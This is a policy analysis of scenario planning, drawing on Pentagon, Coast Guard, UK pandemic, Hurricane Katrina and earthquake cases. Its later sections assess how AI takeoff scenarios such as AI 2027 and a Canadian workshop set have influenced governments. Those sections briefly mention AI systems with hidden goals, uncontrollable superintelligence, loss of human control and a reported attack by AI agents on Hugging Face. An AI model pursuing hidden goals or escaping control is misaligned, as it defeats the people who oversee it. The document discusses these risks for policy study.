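The delays only partly explain the lack of variety. Officials told GAO that the services were reluctant to carry out or share unconventional analysis because it might put their own forces at risk. The services also used their role in writing the scenarios to include equipment they favored. A study based on a scenario that includes aircraft carriers will probably conclude that the country needs them.

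Some doubtful assumptions went untested. All four services tended to assume their units would be highly ready when a war began, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take at least four years. In its reply, the Pentagon said the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use, and that the system had suffered from poor implementation rather than poor design. GAO agreed that the services did some testing, but service officials had told its auditors that they had few analysts and seldom examined alternatives unless ordered to.

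When leaders did order analysis that varied the assumptions, the results could be useful. For its 2019 budget, the Air Force compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters with different levels of spending on munitions and base defense. It found that it could reduce risk by holding fighter purchases steady, rather than increasing them, and spending the savings on munitions. This is probably the best evidence in the review that varying the assumptions can improve a real decision, though the change was fairly small and no war has tested it.

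Changing the format wouldn't remove the armed services' motive to protect their own interests. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* argues that planning around a Chinese attack on Taiwan distorts American forces and that planners should consider more places and time periods. But it predicts that the services will protect their interests under any method. AI companies and the ministries that promote them have similar motives. A company asked to write the scenarios for its own regulation would have good reason to leave out any in which its safety tests fail.

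### What has changed since 2019

The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since marked them as implemented. In April 2021 the department set up an Analysis Working Group, which can independently assess any analysis behind a decision that reaches the secretary or deputy secretary. In February 2022 the deputy secretary issued standards for such analyses. An analysis of a whole military campaign must include at least one case based on the common scenario, and should also include cases that depart from it. Analysts must offer several options instead of a single recommendation, point out their key assumptions, and test what happens if a new technology performs better or worse than expected.

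These rules require much of what Davis had been asking for. GAO closed the recommendations because the department had issued memos, set up the group and updated its main scenarios, but those steps don't show that the analysis has changed any large purchase. The 2022 memo doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date, and GAO notes that doing so will take sustained attention. There is some reason for caution, since GAO had already criticized the Pentagon's 2006 defense review for failing to compare options for organizing and sizing its forces.

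An AI agency could easily copy the rule about cases. Every proposal would have to work in the agency's standard scenario and in at least two others that the proposers chose because those scenarios might make it fail.

### The Coast Guard before and after September 11

The US Coast Guard began planning with scenarios three years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to an article quoted in Cherryflava's *How thinking long-term can improve how you manage in the short-term*, the service mostly reacted to events when Admiral James Loy took command in 1998. He wanted it to also think about long-term strategy, without becoming slower in emergencies. The Coast Guard named its first exercise Project Long View. In 2003 it revised the exercise to reflect its needs after the attacks and renamed it Evergreen. It has repeated the exercise in cycles ever since.

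In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, Scoblic studied the program when it was 23 years old to learn how such an effort takes root, survives and influences strategy. Its long life is unusual; the Pentagon's system, by comparison, lost two of its three lead offices within about 13 years. A service that has worked through several rounds of scenarios should have more officers who know how to use them than one that has done so only once.

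It is harder to establish whether the scenarios changed what the Coast Guard bought or did. A Business of Government article that draws on an interview with a Coast Guard officer credits Evergreen with identifying cyberspace as a strategic priority, but many other organizations reached the same view without Evergreen. CNAS (2022), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, quotes a 2020 finding by a RAND center that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning "generally lack obvious connections" to any systematic work on the future. An exercise can influence people without leaving a written record, but one would expect some visible links after more than 20 years.

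September 11 also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the scenarios. After the attacks, every American security agency had new reasons to watch for threats and more money, so the Coast Guard would have changed a great deal even without Long View. The most convincing evidence would be a system that the Coast Guard ordered before the attacks because of a scenario, and that a similar agency without scenarios did not order.

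The Coast Guard has since tried to connect the exercise more closely to strategy. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* describes a game designed to test the service's strategy in several plausible futures. In its second year, players had to carry out the 2022 strategy and learned which future they were in only partway through. This kept them from tailoring their early decisions to one scenario, as the experts in the infrastructure workshops had tended to do. An AI agency could run the same game by having staff make a year of decisions before telling them whether progress had stalled or taken off.

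### What scenarios have done for public policy

Evidence from more governments isn't much stronger. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenarios or methods for using them, and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits people often claim. The few studies that measured effectiveness were generally favorable, but only one, the British study of water companies and IT consultancies, looked at how organizations performed.

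Researchers at RAND and its European branch wrote the review. One of them, Robert Lempert, helped develop robust decision making, a computer-based way to test plans against many futures. They reported finding no study that later checked whether organizations that used scenarios to find robust strategies had done better, even though their background gave them every reason to report that such plans work. The review is 17 years old, so it can't show what later research has found, but the company studies published since then haven't filled that gap.

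Policymakers made only limited use of scenarios. One study of climate scenarios found that researchers mostly used them as inputs for more modeling, although the scenarios could also help frame public debate. A company's scenario team usually works for one set of executives, but an environmental problem involves many government departments with different aims, so it may be unclear who the scenarios are for. At a Dutch planning institute, the people working on one project held three contradictory views of what its scenario axes meant, and they published the results without agreeing. AI policy also involves many departments, so an AI scenario exercise should probably name one official who has to respond to it.

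Governments may also need probabilities more than companies do. The review suggests that probabilities help when the audience is large and varied and the scenarios differ in a few measurable ways, but help less when a small group uses detailed stories to explore possible futures. By that standard, probabilities would suit a published set of AI scenarios that differ mainly in speed, but a private workshop for ten officials could do without them.

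The review's most worrying findings for anyone preparing for takeoff are about surprise. The Hart-Rudman commission, which warned in 1999 of a terrorist attack on the scale of September 11, had examined 20 scenario studies of American national security, all of which tended to extend current concerns. Another comparison found a discontinuity in only 11 of 22 scenario studies, and in none of the exercises based on formal models. When a scenario does describe a surprising threat, managers sometimes reject the scenario because they can't deal with the threat. A takeoff scenario could easily provoke that reaction, so it should include at least a few things the reader could do.

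### The end of Global Trends

The best-known American government scenarios were in *Global Trends*, a report that the intelligence community published every four or five years from 1997. Each edition gave incoming policymakers a view of the next 15 to 20 years. The last one, published in March 2021, covered the period to 2040.

The opinion piece *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* defends the series by saying that earlier editions foresaw the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. This is evidence only that the series mentioned those possibilities, which is easy to do. To show that the series improved preparedness, evaluators would have to find an agency that stockpiled masks or hired staff because of it, and then check whether the masks or staff helped.

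In 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group that wrote the reports. Her office, ODNI, said that a draft of the next edition broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. But according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle for an administration that supports fossil fuels. The draft is not public, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

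The same could happen to official AI scenarios. A government that has staked its economic policy on AI may not want its own analysts to publish a scenario in which the technology escapes control or the investment is wasted. Scenario teams outside government face less of this pressure, but they can't require a department to respond.

ODNI still publishes its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, and the 2026 edition has a section on AI. But the report deals mainly with the next 12 months, so a takeoff two years away might not appear in it.

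## What happened when organizations prepared for one storyline?

Like the Pentagon's analysts, British emergency planners came to rely on a single scenario, in their case a pandemic. A public inquiry has since examined more than 18,000 documents to determine the consequences.

### Britain prepares for influenza

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although in 2019 it had a reputation as one of the countries best prepared for one. This is the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which Heather Hallett chairs, and it covers the years before the virus arrived.

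The government's risk assessments described each group of dangers through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version of the event meant to be severe but plausible. Officials used two for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease.

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
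| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 fell into the gap between them. By June 2023 Britain had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease. That is over 1,000 times the 2019 figure for a new disease other than flu, and a little over a quarter of the figure for flu. (The flu figure assumed no countermeasures, while the real deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines, so the virus was closer to the flu scenario than these numbers suggest.)

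The health department had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Its expert advisers considered another outbreak like that probable but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. Planners treated the advisers' example as an upper limit. Of their two scenarios, only the one for flu involved a disease that infects millions, and they assumed that planning for flu would cover any other such disease.

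The 2011 plan for that scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of them would die if no treatment worked. For 67 million people, that means up to 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). The aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. According to the plan, it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either abroad or once it reached Britain.

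The UK's preparations reflected this one storyline. By January 2020 officials had drafted emergency legislation and partly prepared to manage large numbers of deaths. England had four treatment centers for airborne diseases like SARS, with two beds each. Public health staff could trace the contacts of a few hundred patients, but no part of the United Kingdom had a system for testing, tracing or isolating people on a much larger scale. When the coronavirus came, the government abandoned the 2011 strategy and improvised a lockdown, which the Treasury had not planned for either.

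### The assumption that nobody could stop it

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that preparing for the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than planning to deal with a disaster instead of trying to prevent it. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months without changing it, so this is partly self-defense. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed, and Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed.

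The mistake came partly from how officials had built the scenario. They left out countermeasures because their effects would depend on the virus and were hard to predict. This is a reasonable way to work out how bad a disease could get, but planners then treated the resulting death toll as something they would have to manage. A labor ministry could easily do the same with AI. If its worst case assumed that 40 percent of workers would lose their jobs within two years while the government did nothing, its staff might plan how to pay the benefits and never ask whether they could slow the layoffs.

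The main rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, repeated the error in October 2016. It involved more than 950 people over three days. The story began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic, too late for the players to try to stop the virus from spreading. A single scenario that starts too late can hide a problem. If this one had begun with the first ten patients, the players might have noticed that the country had no large-scale testing system.

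### A second scenario that changed very little

Britain had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, eight months before Cygnus. In the scenario for Exercise Alice, three patients arrived at hospitals with MERS, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had controlled its 2015 outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed using hotels for isolation and agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up and a comparison of the costs of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

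The second scenario was of little use because the health department never assigned those actions to anyone. Its staff partly completed some of them, but they did not write the briefing paper on South Korea or finish planning for quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to help, did not learn until autumn 2022 that the exercise had taken place.

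After its experience with MERS, South Korea built up spare hospital beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used them against Covid-19 in January 2020. It had mainly prepared for a repeat of that one outbreak and was fortunate that the next virus was similar, although its success is sometimes used to argue for preparing for many kinds of pandemic. Its officials' belief that they could stop an outbreak probably mattered as much as which disease they had in mind.

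British officials didn't finish preparing for flu either. Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons and a warning that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. In February 2017 ministers agreed that planners should consider both pandemics with different characteristics and more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials' work plan two months later included neither. The board in charge then went a year without meeting, and in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials still hadn't finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons.

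One reason was that the government had moved staff from pandemic work, which was already late, to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Yellowhammer was also a plan for a single scenario, but some of its preparations were useful in a very different emergency. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and other evidence showed that officials had gained larger medicine stockpiles and a better understanding of supply chains.

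Britain's reliance on one scenario explains fairly well why it had no plan for mass testing or quarantine. It doesn't explain the unassigned actions or the unfinished flu plans, which were failures of management, staffing and political attention. Money also mattered, since the health service already ran at full capacity every winter. Hallett agreed with her experts that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

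The scenario may also have distracted ministers once the emergency began. Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the government had focused too much on whether the worst case would happen and too little on what was likely, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. All four of the United Kingdom's governments knew that up to 80 percent of people would be infected in the worst case. Hallett later found that they still let February 2020 become a "lost month", as quoted in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

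### What Hallett recommended, and what the government did

Hallett recommended replacing single worst-case scenarios with a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. For pandemics, planners would consider diseases that kill from 0.01 percent to 10 percent or more of the people infected, and work out beforehand which responses would be proportionate to each. They would also consider prevention, how one emergency might set off another, and what the country could actually do.

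Katharine Hammond, who had run the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, objected that her staff lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Her objection is fair if every scenario needs a full plan. But Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that a country can't keep a specific response ready for everything and should build general capabilities instead. For example, a laboratory network that can expand within weeks is useful against many diseases. Davis made a similar argument to the Pentagon about military forces.

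The UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not rely on a single worst case and said its guidance already required departments to consider several scenarios. But it kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for developing general emergency capabilities. It also promised that by 2026 it would try out a way of assessing risks that gives more weight to the country's preparedness than to each event's likelihood.

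In March 2026 the UK replaced its 2011 pandemic strategy with a new one. The UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) commits all four governments to preparing for diseases that spread in five ways: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The worst case it quotes from the national risk register, with half the population ill and 840,000 deaths, is almost unchanged, but the preparations have changed more. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* announces new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, which the country lacked in 2020.

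The UK government still rehearses one storyline at a time. Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* says the exercise used a single disease, from a group of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Officials deliberately avoided repeating an earlier pandemic. Using one disease seems sensible, because thousands of participants can't respond to five at once. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* says a full report on the exercise is due in winter 2026. Given what happened after Alice and Cygnus, the number of actions officials have completed a year later will be a better measure of the exercise's value than the report.

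### Hurricane Pam was nearly right

British planners could at least say that they had prepared for a different disease from the one that arrived. American officials preparing for a hurricane in New Orleans used a scenario close to what happened.

In 2004 FEMA, the federal disaster agency, paid for an exercise about an invented storm called Hurricane Pam. Federal, state and local officials used assumptions based on scientific research to work through what would happen if a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane hit New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, and the US Senate's investigation, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that the exercise had foreshadowed most of Katrina's impacts.

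Officials also had good warning of the real storm. The House of Representatives' Select Committee found that accurate and timely forecasts had prevented further loss of life, and that the exercise showed that every level of government understood the danger. The committee still judged the response far too small for the need.

The most obvious reason is that the plans weren't finished. Efforts to get federal support for a New Orleans plan began in 1999, but FEMA didn't fund the work until 2004. Draft plans began to appear in early 2005, which left officials at most about eight months to complete them, train people and buy what they needed. If the money had come in 2000, they would have had around four more years. FEMA was also short of funds going into the 2005 hurricane season.

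According to *Hurricane Katrina*, some officials took the initiative to apply ideas from the drafts, with some success in critical parts of the response. This suggests that the scenario was useful but that officials did too little to follow up on it. Writing several hurricane scenarios would probably have made things worse, since the same planners would have had even less time to finish each plan.

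The exercise also confirmed that a storm like this would overwhelm state and local agencies and that they would need federal help, but knowing this didn't put buses or boats in place. The House Select Committee described a "vast divide between policy creation and policy implementation". Likewise, a finance ministry might learn from a takeoff story that it can't find out what AI companies are doing, but it is no better prepared until someone has agreed to give it that information and tested the arrangement.

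Hurricane Pam is a useful case because its scenario was nearly correct, so a bad forecast can't explain why the government was unready. If a government can be this unready for a familiar danger even with an accurate scenario, better forecasts of AI progress won't be enough to prepare one for takeoff.

### The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stress test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee a large share of American home loans. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the two companies and ordered it to run a stress test, a calculation of whether they had enough capital to survive a prescribed disaster. The disaster lasted ten years and combined a large rise or fall in interest rates with mortgage losses like those in the American region hit worst in the past, which turned out to be four southern states in the 1980s.

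The rule took about a decade to come into force. The companies were still passing the test in 2008, the year the government had to take them over. The Treasury eventually provided about $190 billion in support, though the companies later paid large sums back.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), three economists who studied the failure, blame two decisions by the regulator, each of which led to a serious underestimate of the losses. The regulator chose too mild a scenario for house prices, and it never updated the statistical model that turned falling prices into predicted losses. It had fitted the model to older loans and kept using it even as lenders changed what they sold and to whom.

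The two errors also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test predicts losses of $10 billion. Assuming a realistic fall in house prices would double that, and using an up-to-date model would double it again, to $40 billion. A regulator who corrected only one error would expect losses of $20 billion, half the true amount.

Adding scenarios would have fixed only part of this. A second scenario with a deep national slump would have corrected the mild house-price assumption, but the old model would still have underestimated the losses in every scenario. People planning for AI could make the same mistake. A finance ministry might test its budget against five futures but use the same payroll tax formula in all of them, based on years when AI did very little work. The results would look reassuringly varied, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

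The failure was partly political and legal. Congress had written the outline of the disaster into law and the regulator had put the details into a formal rule, so both were slow to change. The Federal Reserve now writes a new severe scenario for large banks every year. An AI regulator that requires companies to pass a test should probably write a new one every year too, because a fixed test becomes easier to prepare for and less relevant as the technology changes.

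### The ShakeOut earthquake

The best case for a single story comes from southern California. In 2008 the US Geological Survey and its partners published the ShakeOut scenario, which more than 300 experts helped prepare. In the scenario, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas fault kills about 1,800 people and causes about $213 billion in damage.

The scientists chose a plausible large earthquake, without claiming that the next one would be exactly like it, and worked through the consequences in detail, from the shaking in each area to the fires, broken pipes and lost business afterward. In some places, roads, railways, power lines and gas pipes cross the fault close together. A utility planning alone might assume that its repair crews could reach the damage, but planners who share a scenario can see that the earthquake would break the road too.

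Emergency agencies used the scenario for a statewide exercise in November 2008. In the same week, more than five million people signed up for a public drill in which they dropped to the floor, took cover under something sturdy and held on. The drill became an annual event and spread to other states and countries.

The scenario also had some influence on building rules. Lucy Jones, the seismologist who led the work, spent 2014 advising the mayor of Los Angeles on earthquake safety. In 2015 the city required owners to strengthen thousands of older buildings, either wooden apartment blocks with weak ground floors or brittle concrete buildings. The link between the scenario and a costly decision is more direct here than most organizations can show, because Jones worked on both.

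It is still hard to say how much of this the scenario caused. The Northridge earthquake of 1994 had already shown how deadly weak ground floors could be, and San Francisco ordered owners to strengthen similar buildings in 2013, two years before Los Angeles. The drill figures count participants, many of whom were probably already more careful than average. ShakeOut is good evidence that one scenario can lead to action, but it can't yet show that the action saves lives, because the region hasn't since had an earthquake like the one in the scenario.

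### When one storyline is enough

ShakeOut worked partly because earthquakes are a familiar hazard. If the next one occurs on a different fault, or has a magnitude of 7.2, people still need to take cover and weak buildings still need strengthening. Influenza looked just as familiar to British planners, but much of their plan was useless against a different virus. Before relying on a single story, planners should change some of its main details and check how many of their preparations would still help.

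By that test, a single story suits some AI emergencies. A hospital could rehearse the sudden loss of the AI system that schedules its operations. Whether the cause was a cyberattack, a bankruptcy or a government order, staff would need paper records and a way to run the wards. A single story is much less suitable for a whole takeoff, such as the one in *AI 2027*, because the right preparations depend on who is ahead and who controls the systems.

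A single story is most valuable when many organizations have to act together. Water companies, hospitals and fire departments have to imagine the same earthquake to discover that they are all counting on the same road. AI companies, power suppliers and government departments could find similar problems by working through one takeoff story, even a rather unlikely one. For example, three agencies might each expect another to order a dangerous system shut down. The story needs enough detail to reveal where plans conflict, but its exact dates matter much less.

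A single story is also safer to use when the exercise is quick to run. An earthquake drill takes a few minutes, so schools and offices can repeat it every year and change the details. Cygnus took three days and involved more than 950 people, and no exercise in the years before Covid-19 tested a new disease on the scale of a pandemic. A ministry that can run a takeoff exercise in one afternoon can try a different story the next quarter. If an exercise takes a year to organize, the ministry will probably rely on its lessons for several years, so the choice of story matters far more.

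## Have AI scenarios changed what governments and companies do?

Politicians have read AI scenarios, cited them in parliament and heard testimony from a scenario author. Canadian security officials have spent a day working through a set of them. Budgets, rules and emergency plans that exist because of a scenario are much harder to find.

Governments and companies can respond to a scenario with attention, discussion or preparation, which differ in how much they help. Attention means somebody with power read or mentioned the scenario. Discussion means a group used it to think through what might happen. Preparation means an organization decided, bought or rehearsed something because of it.

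### Who read *AI 2027*

JD Vance is the most powerful known reader of *AI 2027*. Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *The New York Times* in May 2025 (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). When Douthat interviewed Vance soon afterwards, Vance said he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance didn't name the paper, but Axios and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* both identify it as *AI 2027*.

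Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He hoped Pope Leo would provide moral leadership, which he thought the American government was not equipped to do. On jobs, Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than before cash machines. In *AI 2027*, AI systems outdo people at every cognitive task within about three years of that interview, so the story seems not to have persuaded him on this point.

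Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the exchange about a pause. In *AI #117*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Vance was taking the situation seriously and might accept a pause if China joined. But se gyges, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, argued that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it "appears to have failed completely". Neither had a record of what Vance thought before he read the scenario, so his answer can't show whether it changed his mind.

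*AI 2027* also came up in the UK House of Lords in January 2026, when Lord Pitkeathley mentioned the risks it highlights and asked how the government was preparing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Lord Leong, replied that the AI Security Institute studies such risks and works with partners abroad. The institute dates from 2023, so *AI 2027* can't have prompted its creation. When another peer asked for a timetable for promised legislation on superintelligence, Leong described the government's general approach to regulation and gave no date.

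Neither exchange connects *AI 2027* to a budget, a rule or a plan. The scenario has drawn officials' attention, but it has few other known effects on governments. Officials seldom credit an essay in public when they change a policy, so it may have had effects that outsiders can't see.

### *AI 2040* and the Senate

A recommendation's influence should be easier to trace than a forecast's, because people can check whether anyone followed it. No government has adopted Plan A, the deal between the United States and China that *AI 2040* proposes. At the launch in July 2026, Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right thing even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". He told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into a more compelling plan. If the scenario influences policy indirectly,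 through such people, five months is too soon to judge its effect.

Much of the early discussion was about whether the problem exists. According to thezvi, the loudest objection was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to make sacrifices for a slowdown. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more practical objection, that the plan seems to assume political leaders will see AI as inseparable from competition with China by 2028. The commenter thinks most politicians treat the two as unrelated issues, which would leave their governments with no reason to look for a deal.

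*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes what may be the closest the group has come to influencing lawmakers directly. On September 30, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management that AI companies had about a 50 percent chance of automating their whole research process by the end of 2028. This was more than attention, because senators could question him about the forecast.

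It isn't clear that the scenarios caused this. Earlier in September, insiders at Anthropic had warned that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Kokotajlo's testimony also mentioned a recent attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in the company. A subcommittee might well have invited him that month even if he had never written a scenario.

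### The British scenarios in use

The foreword to the 2026 edition of the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios states that officials across government have used the first set to test policies, and the summary adds that the scenarios are in regular demand. That demand suggests departments find them useful, though the Office is describing its own product. Neither the foreword nor the summary names a policy that changed as a result.

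A stress test can easily change nothing, either because the policy passes or because it fails and ministers go ahead anyway. Outsiders could tell which had happened if departments kept a short record of each test, with the draft policy, any scenario in which it failed, and what they changed. If a health service shortened its AI contract after the test, the drafts from before and after would be good evidence of preparation. The Office could publish a few of these records once the contracts were signed.

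The Lords session, held nine months after the Office published the first set of scenarios, offers a small hint about their reach. Eight peers asked Lord Leong about AI, and he talked about the AI Security Institute, computing power, "growth zones" and £500 million for British AI, but never mentioned the government's own scenarios. Ministers with a minute to answer usually prefer to talk about money and institutions, so this doesn't prove much. But the original question was whether Britain was adequately prepared, and a plan that the scenarios had visibly improved would have been a good answer.

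The Office kept the scenarios broad so that every department could use them, and it asks each policy team to work out the implications for its own area. A labor ministry that attends a briefing on Take-Off, for example, still has to estimate how many people would claim benefits and how quickly its computers could process the payments.

### A day in Ottawa

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, gives a fuller account of officials using a set of scenarios. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (a Canadian think tank) and the Privy Council Office (which supports the prime minister and cabinet) held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies.

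The organizers built the scenarios from three factors: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. They chose five futures for 2030 that would reveal neglected security risks:

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defenses |
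| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but below human level overall | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

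This set avoids one weakness of the British one, whose only takeoff scenario also has AI systems with hidden goals. The Canadian participants could compare a superintelligence that obeys its owner with one that obeys nobody, and the report makes different recommendations for each. It recommends safeguards against tyranny that stop a chief executive and a few allies, or one political faction, from taking control of a powerful system. To prevent loss of control, it recommends a ban on building such systems until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

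The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. The design of the exercise partly determined this conclusion, because the organizers had sent participants a background paper with the five scenarios, three of which contain superintelligence. But the workshop took place eight days before *AI 2027* came out, so at least some Canadian security officials were discussing superintelligence before that story could have prompted them to.

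This was clearly discussion, but it is less certain that it led to preparation. The report's recommendations are for governments in general, and its summary gives no Canadian agency a task or a deadline. British officials made much the same mistake after Exercise Alice, their MERS rehearsal. Many of the recommendations also depend on the United States and China, though Canada could begin some alone, such as protecting digital systems from attack and limiting access to tools for making biological material. An evaluator could check in a year whether Canada had begun these.

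The write-up was also slow, coming out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop. It warns that human-level AI and superintelligence could be only one or two years away. On that timetable, publication took more than a third of the available time. Officials who attended the workshop could act before the report came out, but everyone else in government had to wait for it or rely on colleagues who had attended.

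Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest one reason why attention and discussion often don't lead to action. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would lower it to 10 percent or leave it at 20. Nor can readers learn what a policy would change from a vivid story in which their own department does nothing.

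### Can a warning about a race start one?

Publishing a forecast can change the future it describes, an effect known as reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It began as a description of a trend, but chip makers then used it to plan their research because each expected to fall behind if it missed the schedule. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

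Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that he worried companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and cite its account of China to justify cutting corners on safety. This was a prediction, not a report of something a company had done. He argued that such companies would have found another excuse anyway, and he compared staying silent to refusing to tell passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff in case the driver speeds up. He also said that a great many people at AI companies already expected something like *AI 2027*. If so, the scenario probably had little effect on them.

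Governments are a harder case, because a story can make a race look both more dangerous and more likely. Suppose a country scores the possible results from 0 to 10:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 8 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival races, slowing down is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is below 40 percent. The government thinks *p* is 30 percent, so it slows down.

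Its leaders then read a frightening story about two countries racing to build superintelligence. They now consider racing more dangerous and lower its scores from 8 and 3 to 6 and 1. This makes restraint more attractive, since slowing down is now better whenever *p* is below 80 percent. But the story also shows the rival racing, which may raise the leaders' estimate of *p*. They still slow down if their estimate rises to 60 percent, but if it rises to 90 percent they race, even though they fear the result more than before.

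Vance's answer to Douthat was about *p*. He asked whether China would pause too, and didn't say that a pause was unnecessary. *AI 2040* addresses that question better than *AI 2027* because it describes how each country could check what the other was doing. A writer who wants a story to discourage a race should probably spend as much effort on making the rival's restraint believable as on making the disaster frightening.

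The evidence that warnings encourage racing is as weak as the evidence that they prevent it. In the House of Lords, a question about the risks in *AI 2027* led within minutes to complaints that Britain was too slow to build military AI and data centers. The peers who complained had their own reasons for speaking and probably would have said the same thing without the scenario. Kokotajlo's group has gotten people to listen to the idea of slowing down, but it has not brought about a slowdown. Researchers could learn more by asking officials, before and after they read a scenario, how likely China is to race and whether they would support a verified deal.

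Forecasts are also harder to score when they can change the outcome they predict. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow AI down, its dates would turn out wrong, and anyone who checked only its accuracy would consider it a failure.

Sun also raised the possibility that AI systems trained on *AI 2027* might learn to behave like the ones in it. Kokotajlo took this less seriously. He said that developers should remove the story from the training data, but that nobody should trust a system that a story could turn against its makers.

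A scenario set without probabilities gives companies and governments no single date to race toward. The British scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against them. This should make it harder for officials to treat the future as settled, as critics often say *AI 2027* does. But scenario sets can also encourage a race. The Canadian report lists economic and military decline from adopting AI too slowly among its main risks. An official who reads Hyperpower may favor international cooperation, as the report recommends, or may conclude that the only superintelligence should belong to an ally.

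## How can the two formats be combined for a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff could make a set of scenarios obsolete before anyone has used it. The British government took about 17 months to publish its first AI scenarios, while the takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts from March to December 2027. If a department in that story finished a set in March and took as long to publish it, the set would come out in August 2028, eight months after the takeoff ended.

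A single story, by contrast, may stop being useful after the first event it gets wrong. A ministry might have prepared using a story in which an American company reaches superintelligence first. If a Chinese company got there instead, the chapters about what the leading company asks of Washington would be little help, even if the dates were right.

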